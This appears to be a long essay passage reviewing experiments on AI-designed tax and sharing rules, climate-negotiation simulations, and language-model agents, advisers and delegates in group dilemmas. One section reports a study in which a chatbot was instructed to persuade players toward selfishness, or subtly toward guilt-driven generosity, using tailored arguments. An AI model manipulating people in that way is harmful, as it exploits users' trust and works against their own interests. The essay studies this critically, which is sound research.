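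The simulated citizens also learned on their own to avoid tax. In the 2021 study, the AI planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, so citizens could reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes, and they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate is 20 percent on the first 40 coins, 60 percent on the next 120, and 20 percent on anything above. A citizen who earns 160 coins in each of two periods pays 160 in total, while one who earns 300 and then 20 pays only 112. Citizens did not alternate under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise steadily with income. The AI planner still scored best with the avoidance included.

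Zheng and colleagues could not intuitively explain why the planner set particular rates, and wrote that their results were not ready to be used as policy. A minister who adopted such rates would have trouble justifying them to taxpayers. Danaher raises this objection to decisions that people cannot examine.

### Planners built on language models

The AI Economist's simulated citizens have to learn how to behave from scratch, but a language model can play a citizen straight away because its training text includes a great deal about work and taxes. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model to play 100 workers, each with a short life story and skills based on US census data. One worker, for example, is a 32-year-old founder who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose their weekly hours, and a planner, played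 by the same model, revises the tax rates once per simulated year. The model tries to improve on earlier choices, which are listed in its instructions along with their results, but it is not retrained.

Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improved welfare relative to Saez solutions, but their detailed results show the opposite. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised welfare 93 percent above its level under the actual US rates, while a tuned Saez-style schedule raised it 114 percent. Across two settings, the planner fell 10 to 35 percent short of the Saez benchmark. They found that benchmark by adjusting the planner's own schedule, so the planner had not reached the best taxes available.

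Even the 93 percent figure calls for some caution, because part of the gain may come from pleasing the characters in the life stories. In that setting, workers lost utility whenever the model judged them dissatisfied with their taxes, and a mismatch of a single bracket was enough to halve it. When Karten and colleagues let workers elect the planner, two members of a group of three kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off.

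The planner in *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is a language model that receives a list of incomes and wealth, along with recent figures for equality and productivity. Its instructions are to build the society "that you consider best for society", and it has no formula to maximise. How much weight equality gets therefore depends on the model, and nobody has written that weight down for others to inspect.

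Wang, Fang and colleagues ran the planner for 120 months with 50 simulated households and scored it on equality multiplied by productivity. For the first 40 months it did no better than the Saez formula or the US federal tax. After that it scored higher than both most of the time, including when other language models were used as the planner. Inflation was lowest under the Saez formula and about 8 percent under the AI planner. One language-model planner therefore beat its version of the Saez benchmark and the other fell short, but the two studies used different economies, scores and ways of applying the formula, so they do not show which planner is better.

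### Negotiating without a world government

No planner can tax countries for their emissions, because countries have no common government. Suppose the world consists of 27 equal regions, and any region can spend €1 to prevent €5 of climate damage worldwide. That region avoids only about 19 cents of damage itself, so it gains by not spending. If all 27 spend €1, each avoids €5 of damage. They therefore need an agreement to spend, but each region would still gain by breaking it.

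RICE-N is a simulator for testing such agreements. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) combined an established model of the climate and the economy with regions trained by reinforcement learning. Every five simulated years, the regions negotiate, and then each decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and which tariffs to impose. A region's reward depends on what it consumes, and warming reduces everyone's output. People design the rules of negotiation and use the simulation to test whether self-interested regions cut emissions under them. Older climate models usually took each region's policy as given and did not test whether the region had any reason to follow it.

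In the basic version, a region that accepts a deal has to keep it. If it agrees to a mitigation rate of at least 20 percent, the program removes all lower rates from its options. This leaves out the hardest part of climate diplomacy, getting countries to keep their promises, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They suggest that regions could instead observe which others break their promises and learn to punish them. The regions are also fictitious, though the model's main parameters fit real data.

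Zhang and colleagues offered RICE-N as the basis for a competition, and others soon proposed changes. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, had 27 regions negotiate through existing trade groups, which would work like customs unions that also require members to cut emissions. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, proposed adding an AI planner that recommends coordinated actions to the regions. They also proposed representing interest groups within each region, since a government that signs a treaty still has to win the support of its own voters and industries. These are proposals for better simulations and do not show that any treaty would work.

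### Artificial players who copy their neighbours

AI could also change a group's behaviour by joining it. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated a public goods game for groups of five. Each coin contributed is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally, so the contributor gets back r/5 coins and loses coins on the contribution unless r is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some players with artificial ones and tested three policies for them.

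When the artificial players always contributed, the others had no more reason to do so than before, because a coin still brought its owner only r/5. When players could control the artificial ones around them, they made these contribute and kept their own money. Only the third policy worked, in which the artificial players copied the player whose turn it was. Suppose two of the four neighbours are artificial. A player who contributes now brings in three coins instead of one and gets back 3r/5, so contributing pays once r reaches 1.67. In general, with k neighbours of whom a share ρ are artificial, the condition is

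r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

The mathematics is sound, but the model makes mimicry look cheaper and easier than it would be. Its artificial players copy perfectly, and it ignores the cost of the coins they contribute. A real AI delegate would be spending its owner's money, and the owner might object to matching a stranger's generosity. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studies a different kind of artificial agent, placed at random in a social network. It proves that cooperation is highest when these agents make up an intermediate share of the population, so adding more of them does not always help.

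The players in Hintze and Adami's study, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026, were probabilities of contributing, not human participants. These probabilities evolved over 10,000 generations as the higher-scoring ones left more copies. Kish (2026) nonetheless wrote in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a notice for Michigan State University, that the AI agents "override natural human greed".

### Can language models sustain a shared resource?

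A planner's job would be easier if the agents could look after a common-pool resource themselves. Researchers often test this with GovSim, a simulation from 2024 in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The pool holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents who take 10 each leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can harvest 600 units over twelve rounds. If they take 15 each, only 25 units remain and grow to 50, and the next harvest empties the pool. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the models in the original tests did not sustain the resource, mainly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests.

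Newer models still overuse a shared resource when it cannot meet demand. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model in charge of households that share an energy reserve. Each agent had to protect its own household's supply, and the agents could not communicate. The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could renew itself as fast as the households needed energy. When need exceeded the maximum renewal by 20 percent, all three kinds of agent overdrew, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had on average fallen below the level at which it renews fastest.

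The agents behaved as if they were impatient, and damaged their own future supply. Selfishness alone does not explain this, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish households would have kept the reserve going if they had given later rounds enough weight.

Selfish strategies can still take over when people choose what their agents do. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive models write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions to serve either the group or the user. They then simulated users who copied whichever model and instruction earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total earnings fell. In their public goods game, each contributed coin is doubled and shared among the group, so a contributor gets back half a coin for each one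 contributed in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Giving agents the power to make rules has not solved the problem either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and can write laws as short computer programs, then vote on them. In the harshest version, there are too few fish to support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. A human group might well vote the same way, and some people would not consider that a failure.

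Agents' choices also depend on the roles that researchers give them. Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the commons*, had language models speak for six firms that share a river basin with little water in the dry season. After four rounds of discussion, the six had to choose between flexible water use, with trading and few limits, and restricted use, with tighter collective limits in dry periods. The researchers ran the discussion eight times:

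| Who spoke for the firms | What the moderator added | Runs | Unanimous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company experts | Little beyond the rules | 3 | Flexible use |
| Company experts | Warnings of shortages, crop losses and higher costs | 2 | Flexible use |
| Company experts | An explicit mention of the tragedy of the commons | 1 | Flexible use |
| Landowners focused on the long term | – | 1 | Restricted use |
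| Landowners focused on short-term returns | – | 1 | Flexible use |

The experts responded to the warnings by arguing that firms could adapt by trading water, storing it or changing crops, and that high prices would discourage overuse. Only the landowners with a long-term outlook chose limits. However, that result comes from a single run with one family of models, and giving agents the role of caring about the basin's future largely builds in their answer. A ministry that used such a debate to explore water policy could get either recommendation by changing the agents' roles.

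### When the citizens are invented

The AI Economist and TaxAgent simulations give different results for an economy without taxes. In the AI Economist, the untaxed market produces the most because taxes discourage work. In TaxAgent, it has the lowest productivity, which that study defines as average wealth. Both results depend on how the researchers built their simulated economies, and neither is evidence about a real one.

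Simulated citizens with names, jobs and opinions look more realistic than ones that begin by wandering around a map, but they may not behave more like real people. Karten and colleagues used census data to give their workers a realistic spread of skills. The optimal tax depends on how people with those skills change their hours when taxes rise, and those reactions came from the language model, not the census data. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a benchmark in which even the strongest language models matched human answers only modestly across twenty datasets on human behaviour.

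As in any wide search, a planner that compares millions of tax schedules will tend to favour those that score well because of such errors. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can also settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. Simulated citizens cannot consent for real ones, so the votes that workers in the LLM Economist cast for their planners give actual taxpayers no reason to accept the result.

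Simulation is more useful for finding faults in a rule before it takes effect. If selfish programs can break a treaty or exploit a tax, people may do the same. To learn whether a rule works, researchers have to test it on people. Zheng and colleagues did this in their 2020 study, with online workers who played for money. The AI's tax schedule did better than the Saez formula on a measure that favours low earners. On equality multiplied by productivity, the two did about equally well, although the AI's schedule had led by 16 percent among simulated citizens.

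## Rules designed by AI and tested on groups of people

A team at Google DeepMind has tried to avoid disappointments like the AI Economist's by training AI systems on virtual players that imitate recorded human play. In one of the team's two main studies, the AI designed a rule to win votes, and in the other it managed the flower field to raise total earnings.

### Three ways to share a common fund

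Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, the same amount for all three. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it. The researchers began with three rules that match well-known positions in political philosophy:

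- Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone gets an equal share.
- Under the libertarian rule, players get back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Under the liberal egalitarian rule, shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that players put in, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10.

Suppose the three poorer players have 4 coins each. The four contributions add up to 11 coins, which grow to 17.6:

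| | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Player A | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Player B | 2 of 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Player C | 0 of 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Player C does best under equal shares, so that rule encourages free riding. The libertarian rule removes that incentive, but it also makes each player's return depend only on their own contribution and leaves the rich player far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards A's sacrifice partly at the expense of the rich player, who puts in 5 coins, gets back 4.4, and would have done better by keeping everything.

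In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarianism and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, which matters a great deal when that player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. To win an election in this game, a rule has to appeal to the three poorer voters without discouraging the richest player from contributing.

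### A rule trained to win votes

The researchers searched for such a rule in a loop:

1. They collected records of people playing under various rules, about 4,000 of them in pilot tests.
2. They trained neural networks to predict a player's next contribution from what everyone had received and contributed so far. These networks became the virtual players.
3. They let an AI system divide the fund in simulated games. Its score was the number of votes that the virtual players would cast for its rule against a rival.
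4. They had new groups of people play ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then vote on which to play again for money.
5. They added the new records to the old ones and started again.

The virtual players had to vote as well as play. In the pilot tests, people's votes depended mostly on how much they got from the fund relative to the coins they started with. If the AI's rule paid a virtual player one round's endowment more over the ten rounds than the rival rule did, the player had an 80 percent chance of voting for the AI's rule. For real voters, a rule's chance of being replayed equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

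Majorities can run in circles, as in the earlier example with the carbon tax, and then no rule beats all the others. To find the strongest opponent, Koster and colleagues held a tournament among a whole family of rules that blend the three above, with the virtual players as voters. The liberal egalitarian rule came out as the one that no other rule in the family could beat. The AI's rule, which was outside this family, then faced it and four other opponents in votes by real people:

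| Opponent | Voters | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The AI's rule did better against the liberal egalitarian rule when the players were more equal. It won 64.5 percent of the votes when everyone received 10 coins and 54.5 percent under moderate inequality. Under the greatest inequality, where redistribution matters most, it won 47.4 percent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

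The winning rule is a variant of that idea. It pays people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. The researchers deliberately gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, which let them plot its whole policy on a chart and describe it in words.

The fourth opponent in the table tested whether the human records were necessary. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI in the same way, except that its virtual players were rational agents that maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. In games with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left all four players worse off. When all four started with the same amount, the two AI rules did about equally well.

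Human records may still not be essential. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same team, describes another way to train a planner without them. Simulated players adapt quickly to each version of the rule, while the planner changes the rule slowly over many batches of players. The resulting rule encouraged simulated players to contribute, and it also worked with real groups under comparable conditions.

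For the contest with human referees, the researchers recruited 61 former players, trained them for about an hour on virtual citizens, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. These referees were too lenient with rich players who contributed little, and gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. They could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the AI could not, but the AI had practised on about five million simulated games. The voters did not know which referee was human, so we can't tell from the result whether people would knowingly choose an AI.

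### How democratic is Democratic AI?

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the method's name. They describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that finding the most popular policy is only part of democracy, which also needs leaders whom voters can hold to account, organisations that speak for particular groups, and debate in which people may change their minds. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences arguably leaves no room for such debate. They fear that calling such systems democratic could prepare the public for more technocratic government.

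In the experiment, people voted on rules they had experienced for ten rounds, whereas most voters have not experienced a tax proposal before they vote on it. But the participants never discussed the rules, and nobody explained the rules to them. Some might have voted differently if they had heard why the rich player was getting so little, or if the rich player had argued for keeping more.

An AI trained to win majority votes may also neglect minorities, a problem that more discussion may not solve. In this game the poor outnumber the rich, so helping them can win votes. With three rich players and one poor one, the same objective could favour a rule that neglects the poor player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, as constitutions do. They also say that their results do not support "AI government", and present the method as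 a way to develop policies that elected representatives would then decide on.

### A planner for the flower field

In the second study the fund became a common-pool resource, so a bad round could damage all later ones. The number of flowers in the field at the start of the next round is

next R = min(200, R − E + 1.4 × C)

where R is the present number, E is what the manager hands out, and C is what the players put back.

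The researchers wrote the equal and proportional rules as two ends of one formula. A player who put back c flowers in the last round, out of a total of C, now receives

share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C

The equal rule has w = 1 and the proportional rule w = 0. A "mixed" rule used w = 0.5.

Koster and colleagues fitted their virtual players to 537 recorded games. They tested the trained AI manager and the three simple rules on 160 new groups, 40 for each manager:

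| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | All four players still active at the end | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | more than half of the games that lasted | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the AI's rule earned about 150 percent more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. The equal and mixed rules had low Gini coefficients mainly because most of their groups ruined the field. But 35 percent of the fields under the AI's rule also died before the end.

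Under the proportional rule, groups that earned more were more unequal, typically because one careful player ended up as the only one left. Among the AI's groups that lasted to the end, those that earned more were more equal, although equality was not part of the AI's score.

Two of the AI's behaviors seem to explain this. When players kept everything, the AI typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. It also divided the flowers more equally when the field was full and concentrated them on reliable players when the field was low.

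The limit of 200 flowers helps to explain why this works. Players who put back 80 percent of a full field return 160 flowers, which would grow to 224 without the limit, so 24 are lost. The manager can then give flowers to an unreliable player with little harm to the field. When the field is half empty, every flower given to someone who keeps it slows the recovery.

### The same idea in one line

The AI manager used a memory of the whole game, which made its policy hard to explain. The researchers therefore looked for a simple formula with the same two habits. They kept the formula for shares but let w depend on the size of the field, tried about a hundred versions on the virtual players, and chose the one that earned the most:

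w = (R/200)²²

An exponent as high as 22 keeps w close to zero until the field is nearly full. Suppose four players put back flowers in the proportions 30, 10, 10 and 0. The formula gives:

| Flowers in the field | w | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 92, 41, 41, 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 102, 37, 37, 4 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 60, 20, 20, 0 |

The fourth player is effectively excluded while the field is low and returns as the field fills up. Players can put back only whole flowers, so someone who receives less than one cannot contribute. With this formula, a player who put back nothing receives less than one flower until the field reaches about 169. A lower exponent would readmit such players earlier, but with shares too small for them to take a proper part in the game.

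An exclusion might last a few rounds. Suppose three players in a full field each put back 36 of their 50 flowers and the fourth keeps everything. The field shrinks to 151, and the fourth player's next share is practically nothing. If everyone now puts back about 80 percent, that player gets about 1 flower in the following round, 15 in the next, and an equal share after that. The player gained an extra 36 flowers by keeping all 50, but lost about as many in the rounds with small shares. Under equal shares the free rider would have lost far less, and under proportional shares they would never have received flowers again.

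In a second experiment, groups earned more under both the AI and the formula than under the proportional rule. Earnings under the AI and the formula did not reliably differ, but the formula produced less inequality than the AI. Koster and colleagues then retrained the AI on 990 games, including many played under the earlier AI and the formula. In a third experiment, with 80 groups for each manager, groups earned more under the retrained AI than under the formula, again with more inequality.

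Players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. This fits Danaher's argument that people need to understand the procedures that govern them. But before playing, people under the formula read how the manager's generosity would change with the size of the field, while those under the AI read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a message the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The higher ratings could therefore come from the explanation, from the more equal results, or from both.

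Each group also rated only the manager it had just played with. Nobody had to choose between more money and a clearer rule, so the experiment does not show that people would give up income for an explanation. Still, a government that found a formula this close to the AI's performance would have good reason to use it, because officials could publish it and citizens could calculate their own shares.

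### How well virtual players stand in for people

Both studies depend on virtual players that behave like real ones. In the flower field game, the virtual players' results closely matched those of new human groups in total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the field lasted. The simulations also correctly predicted that the formula would do about as well as the AI, although the virtual players' training data contained no games played under the formula. Koster and colleagues conclude that such virtual players could in theory be used to test any new rule for this game.

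In *HCMD-zero*, a follow-up to the voting study, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) started from a random rule instead of records from sensible ones. They had people play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they preferred, trained virtual players on the results, improved the rule, and repeated this with new people. After seven cycles and about a quarter as many games as before, they had a rule similar to the earlier winner. It won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This is encouraging for the method, but it is not an independent replication, since the same team used the same game.

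People's behaviour changed with the rule. When the researchers predicted contributions in the fourth cycle, virtual players from the third cycle made errors about 14 percent larger than up-to-date ones, and those from the second cycle about 23 percent larger. A designer needs to know how people will behave under a good rule, but can observe that only after finding one. Repeated testing solves this circular problem in a game, but in a real economy the first few cycles would mean governing people by rules the designers know to be bad. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is suitable only where trying out unfinished rules is safe.

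Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitators can do poorly in situations unlike their training data, and can fail to predict sudden changes in a whole group. For example, few people want a telephone when hardly anyone has one, but once enough people have one, almost everyone wants one. A model trained only on the early years would not predict this. Tax evasion could spread similarly if people pay their taxes mainly because they believe others do.

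Using language models as the virtual players would avoid the need to collect new data, but they can imitate people poorly. In a preregistered test in *General Social Agents* (2025), people divided fairly evenly between two options in most versions of a new game, but an ordinary language model chose one of them far too often. Its choices differed from people's by about 26 percentage points on average. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) instead gives language models profiles of 3,691 real people from 366 public goods games, but it uses only profiles from games with the same options to talk, reward and punish as the game it simulates.

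### From an online game to a tax or a fishery

Small changes to a game can reverse a result even among similar players. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the public goods game, such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested 360 versions on 7,100 people to find out when it helps to let players pay to fine one another.

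Fines raised contributions on average, but they also cost money. The researchers measured the overall effect on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. In the more precise second part of the study, fines raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best setting and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. An experimenter who tested only one of these settings could have confidently concluded that fines work, or that they are harmful.

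The AI rules also penalise free riders, but less wastefully, because withheld coins or flowers remain available to the group. We can therefore infer little from the effect of fines about how these rules would work elsewhere. The DeepMind studies tested the rules in only a few versions of two games, always with groups of four. The best predictor of whether fines helped was whether players could communicate, which they could not do in the flower field. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can often work out and enforce their own limits. An AI planner may bring no benefit to a community that already does so, or may displace its arrangements. Alsobay and colleagues also found that a model trained on many versions of the game could predict results in new ones better than experts could. Testing an AI rule on many versions of a game in the same way would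 be sensible before anyone tries it outside the laboratory.

Experiments also differ from real life in how long they last. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, gave players of a common-pool game a default amount to take. A low default reduced what people took only temporarily, and its effect faded faster than that of a high default. The AI manager held up better over time in a fourth experiment, in which groups played three flower-field games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained AI but fell under the proportional rule. But the three games of about 27 rounds took place in a single session, and people may need years to discover a rule's loopholes.

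The formula would be harder to apply to a fishery than to the flower field, because it is very sensitive to errors in the count. The manager of the field knows exactly how many flowers there are, but biologists can only estimate a fish stock. If the true figure is 190 and the estimate is 10 percent too low, at 171, w falls from 0.32 to 0.03, and a player who put back nothing receives 1.5 units instead of 15. A lower exponent would make the rule less sensitive, but would also change the incentives that made it successful.

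Exclusion also costs a player in the game much less than it would cost a fishing crew. A player who normally keeps 14 flowers a round earns 11 pence from them, so missing five rounds costs about 56 pence. A crew that loses its quota for five seasons may lose its boat, and some crews would fish illegally first. Players in the game could not take flowers without the manager's permission.

The voting study is the closer comparison for taxes, but it leaves out much of what makes taxation difficult. Chance decided who received the larger endowment, so no player could feel entitled to it for having earned it. Players could hold back coins, but they could not hide income, move abroad or pay a lobbyist. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know an AI is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence the final rule. Wealthy taxpayers, for instance, could cut their investments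 during a trial to make a high rate look more harmful than it is.

The review describes the whole field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and AI-designed rules as not ready for real-world use, especially on redistribution or public health. Koster and colleagues suggest looking first for uses where a rule can be tested safely, such as managing queues in an amusement park or rewarding contributions to an online community.

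## AI advisers and delegates in group dilemmas

An AI manager changes the rules a group plays by, while an AI adviser tries to change what people do under the existing rules. In one of the largest experiments on such advice, Møller and colleagues had a language model talk to players of a collective-risk game. They recruited 1,283 people online, who played 307 games of five rounds each. The players had to pay for protection against an imaginary flood. A player who kept all ten tokens in a round without a flood earned 50 cents. Players saw the group's total after each round but not individual contributions, and could not talk to one another.

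The researchers randomly gave each group one kind of help, the same for all its members. With an AI adviser, a round had three steps:

1. Each player entered a first contribution.
2. The player chatted with the AI for at least 30 seconds. The AI had a record of the player's choices so far, and its instructions were to push contributions either up or down.
3. The player confirmed the contribution or changed it.

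Control groups chose once, without help. Another set of groups saw a fixed message in favour of high contributions instead of the chat.

### Advice tailored to the player

In half of the AI conditions, the advice also depended on the player's social value orientation, meaning how much someone cares about other people's gains compared with their own. Before the game, players made nine choices about splitting imaginary money with a stranger. In one, they could take $480 each, or $540 for themselves and $280 for the stranger, or $480 for themselves and $80 for the stranger. Players who chose the equal split at least six times counted as cooperative, and those who took the most money for themselves at least six times counted as individualistic. The $480 and $80 split appeals to competitive people, who want the largest lead, but no player fell into that category.

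The AI then used different arguments for each type:

| | Cooperative player | Individualistic player |
|---|---|---|
| AI that encourages giving | The others are counting on you, and you can set an example | A contribution insures your own earnings against the flood |
| AI that encourages keeping | The others are exploiting your generosity | The flood is only a probability, and every token you give is money lost |

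The results, averaged over whole games, were:

| Help | Rounds in which the group met its target (of 5) | Average contribution (of 10) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

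The fixed message made almost no difference, so a second chance to decide apparently did not help by itself. The cooperative AI raised contributions by only 4 or 5 percent, but groups met their target in about one more round every two games. Small changes matter because a group of five needs 30 tokens to meet the target and collects 31.5 at the control groups' average, so the group can fail if one player gives two tokens less. At the averages under the selfish AI, a group collects only 28 or 27.

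The selfish advice also hurt the people who received it. The AI presented low contributions as the way to earn more, but players with the tailored version earned 28 percent less than those with no help. Suppose five players each give 6 tokens and keep 4. If one gives 4 instead, the group misses its target and has an 80 percent chance of losing the round's money. The player who cut back can then expect an average of 1.2 tokens instead of 4, and the others 0.8. Selfish advice might still raise earnings for someone whose group has tokens to spare, or whose fellow players are not getting the same advice. Møller and colleagues could not test this because everyone in a group had the same adviser.

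### A brief benefit and a longer harm

The cooperative AI helped most in the first round, and its effect then faded. The selfish AI's effect remained significant through all five rounds. The fading is discouraging for using a cooperative adviser in a fishery or a climate agreement, where people have to hold back year after year. A hostile operator could also do more damage because the selfish AI's effect lasts.

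However, players talked to the AI in every round. The experiment therefore shows that selfish advice kept working while players received it, but not whether the harm would have lasted after the advice stopped.

Part of the asymmetry may also come from the design. The selfish AI typically suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative AI suggested giving one more. Groups without help already met the target in 3.75 of five rounds, so they had at most 1.25 rounds to gain and 3.75 to lose. But players also objected more to suggestions to give more, and they tended to answer suggestions to give less with their own calculations. One player reasoned that the group had reached 31 when they gave 8, so 7 might be enough.

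The selfish AI mainly changed the behaviour of cooperative players, whose cooperation a group most needs to keep. Individualistic players gave reliably more only when a cooperative AI tailored its arguments to them. Over the whole game, though, tailoring made the selfish AI more harmful without making the cooperative one more effective.

Møller and colleagues review other research suggesting that messages persuade people better when matched to their psychological profiles, and that language models with personal information about their opponents can beat people in debates. The flood game based its tailoring on only a nine-question test. A company with years of a user's conversations could tailor its arguments much more closely, but this game cannot show how much more that would change what a group does.

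### Information or persuasion

Møller and colleagues cite three other studies as evidence that AI has little or no effect on cooperation. In *Norms in Conflict*, Qiao, Tabarrok, Zubrickas and Cason (2026) set out to explain why AI advisers fail to improve coordination between people. Shen and colleagues (2025) studied social dilemmas in which AI assistance was unequal, and Renoux and colleagues (2025) studied whether feedback from an artificial agent makes people more generous.

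They suggest that the difference comes from what the AI was meant to do. Many economists see failed cooperation as partly a problem of missing information, so they build advisers that fill gaps in players' knowledge or help them think strategically. Persuasion researchers instead study which messages change behaviour, whatever people already know.

Information alone might fail. In the public goods game with 40 pence, a player who gives everything gets back only 20 pence of their own money, so an adviser that explains this correctly gives the player a reason to keep it. Information also does little for people who agree on the facts but disagree about how much each should pay. A rich player may still insist that everyone give the same amount, while a poor player may insist that everyone give the same proportion of their money.

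But nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results. Møller and colleagues did not compare a persuasive AI with an informative one in the same game, and studies with different games and advisers can disagree for many other reasons. Their own experiment also blurred the distinction, because the AI tried to persuade individualistic players with a fact about the game when it told them that a contribution was a kind of insurance. A better test would give two sets of groups the same model, instructed to explain the odds to one set and to argue for generosity to the other.

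The source of advice may matter too. *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024) compared advice from people with advice from AI in three games that people played only once. Players preferred the human advice, were willing to pay more for it, and behaved more generously after receiving it. This may be because AI seems to lack empathy, or because people find it easier to excuse selfishness when a machine advised them. The comparison does not show whether AI advice is better than none, but it suggests that a public body would lose something by replacing human advisers with a chatbot.

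Persuasion has another drawback even when it works. The cooperative AI was instructed to influence players subtly, including by making cooperative players feel mildly guilty about disappointing the team. Coeckelbergh objects that green nudges manage people's behaviour without engaging their reasons, and this objection applies at least as strongly here. If citizens discovered that a climate ministry's chatbot was using such tactics, they might trust its honest advice less.

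### Advising and acting

Zhu and colleagues compared advisers with delegates in a game where three players trade coloured chips. Each colour is worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knows the others' values. On each turn one player offers a trade, which the other two can accept or decline, and the game ends after nine turns.

The 243 participants formed 81 groups. Each group played one game with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order, and players could do without the AI on any turn. They earned $10 plus an average bonus of $4.50 for about 56 minutes. The researchers measured each group's gains as a percentage of the most it could have gained:

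| Players | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 53.7% |
| People with an adviser | 54.3% |
| People with a coach | 56.3% |
| People with a delegate | 62.1% |
| AI agents only, in simulation | 59.5% |

The AI could make good trades, but groups that only took its advice gained almost nothing from it. Delegating to the AI probably helps, but this has not been established. The delegate's lead over people without AI is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The figure for people without AI comes from an earlier study with 72 participants, so people were not randomly assigned to have AI or go without it.

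Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to trades that people avoid. People tend to offer even swaps, such as one chip for one, because these look fair. Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to Ann and 20 to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 to Ann and 30 to Ben. If Ann offers one red chip for one green, Ben declines because he would lose 10 cents. If she offers seven red for three green, she gains 80 cents and he gains 50. The delegate made more of these large, uneven offers. People with an adviser often edited such offers or made their own.

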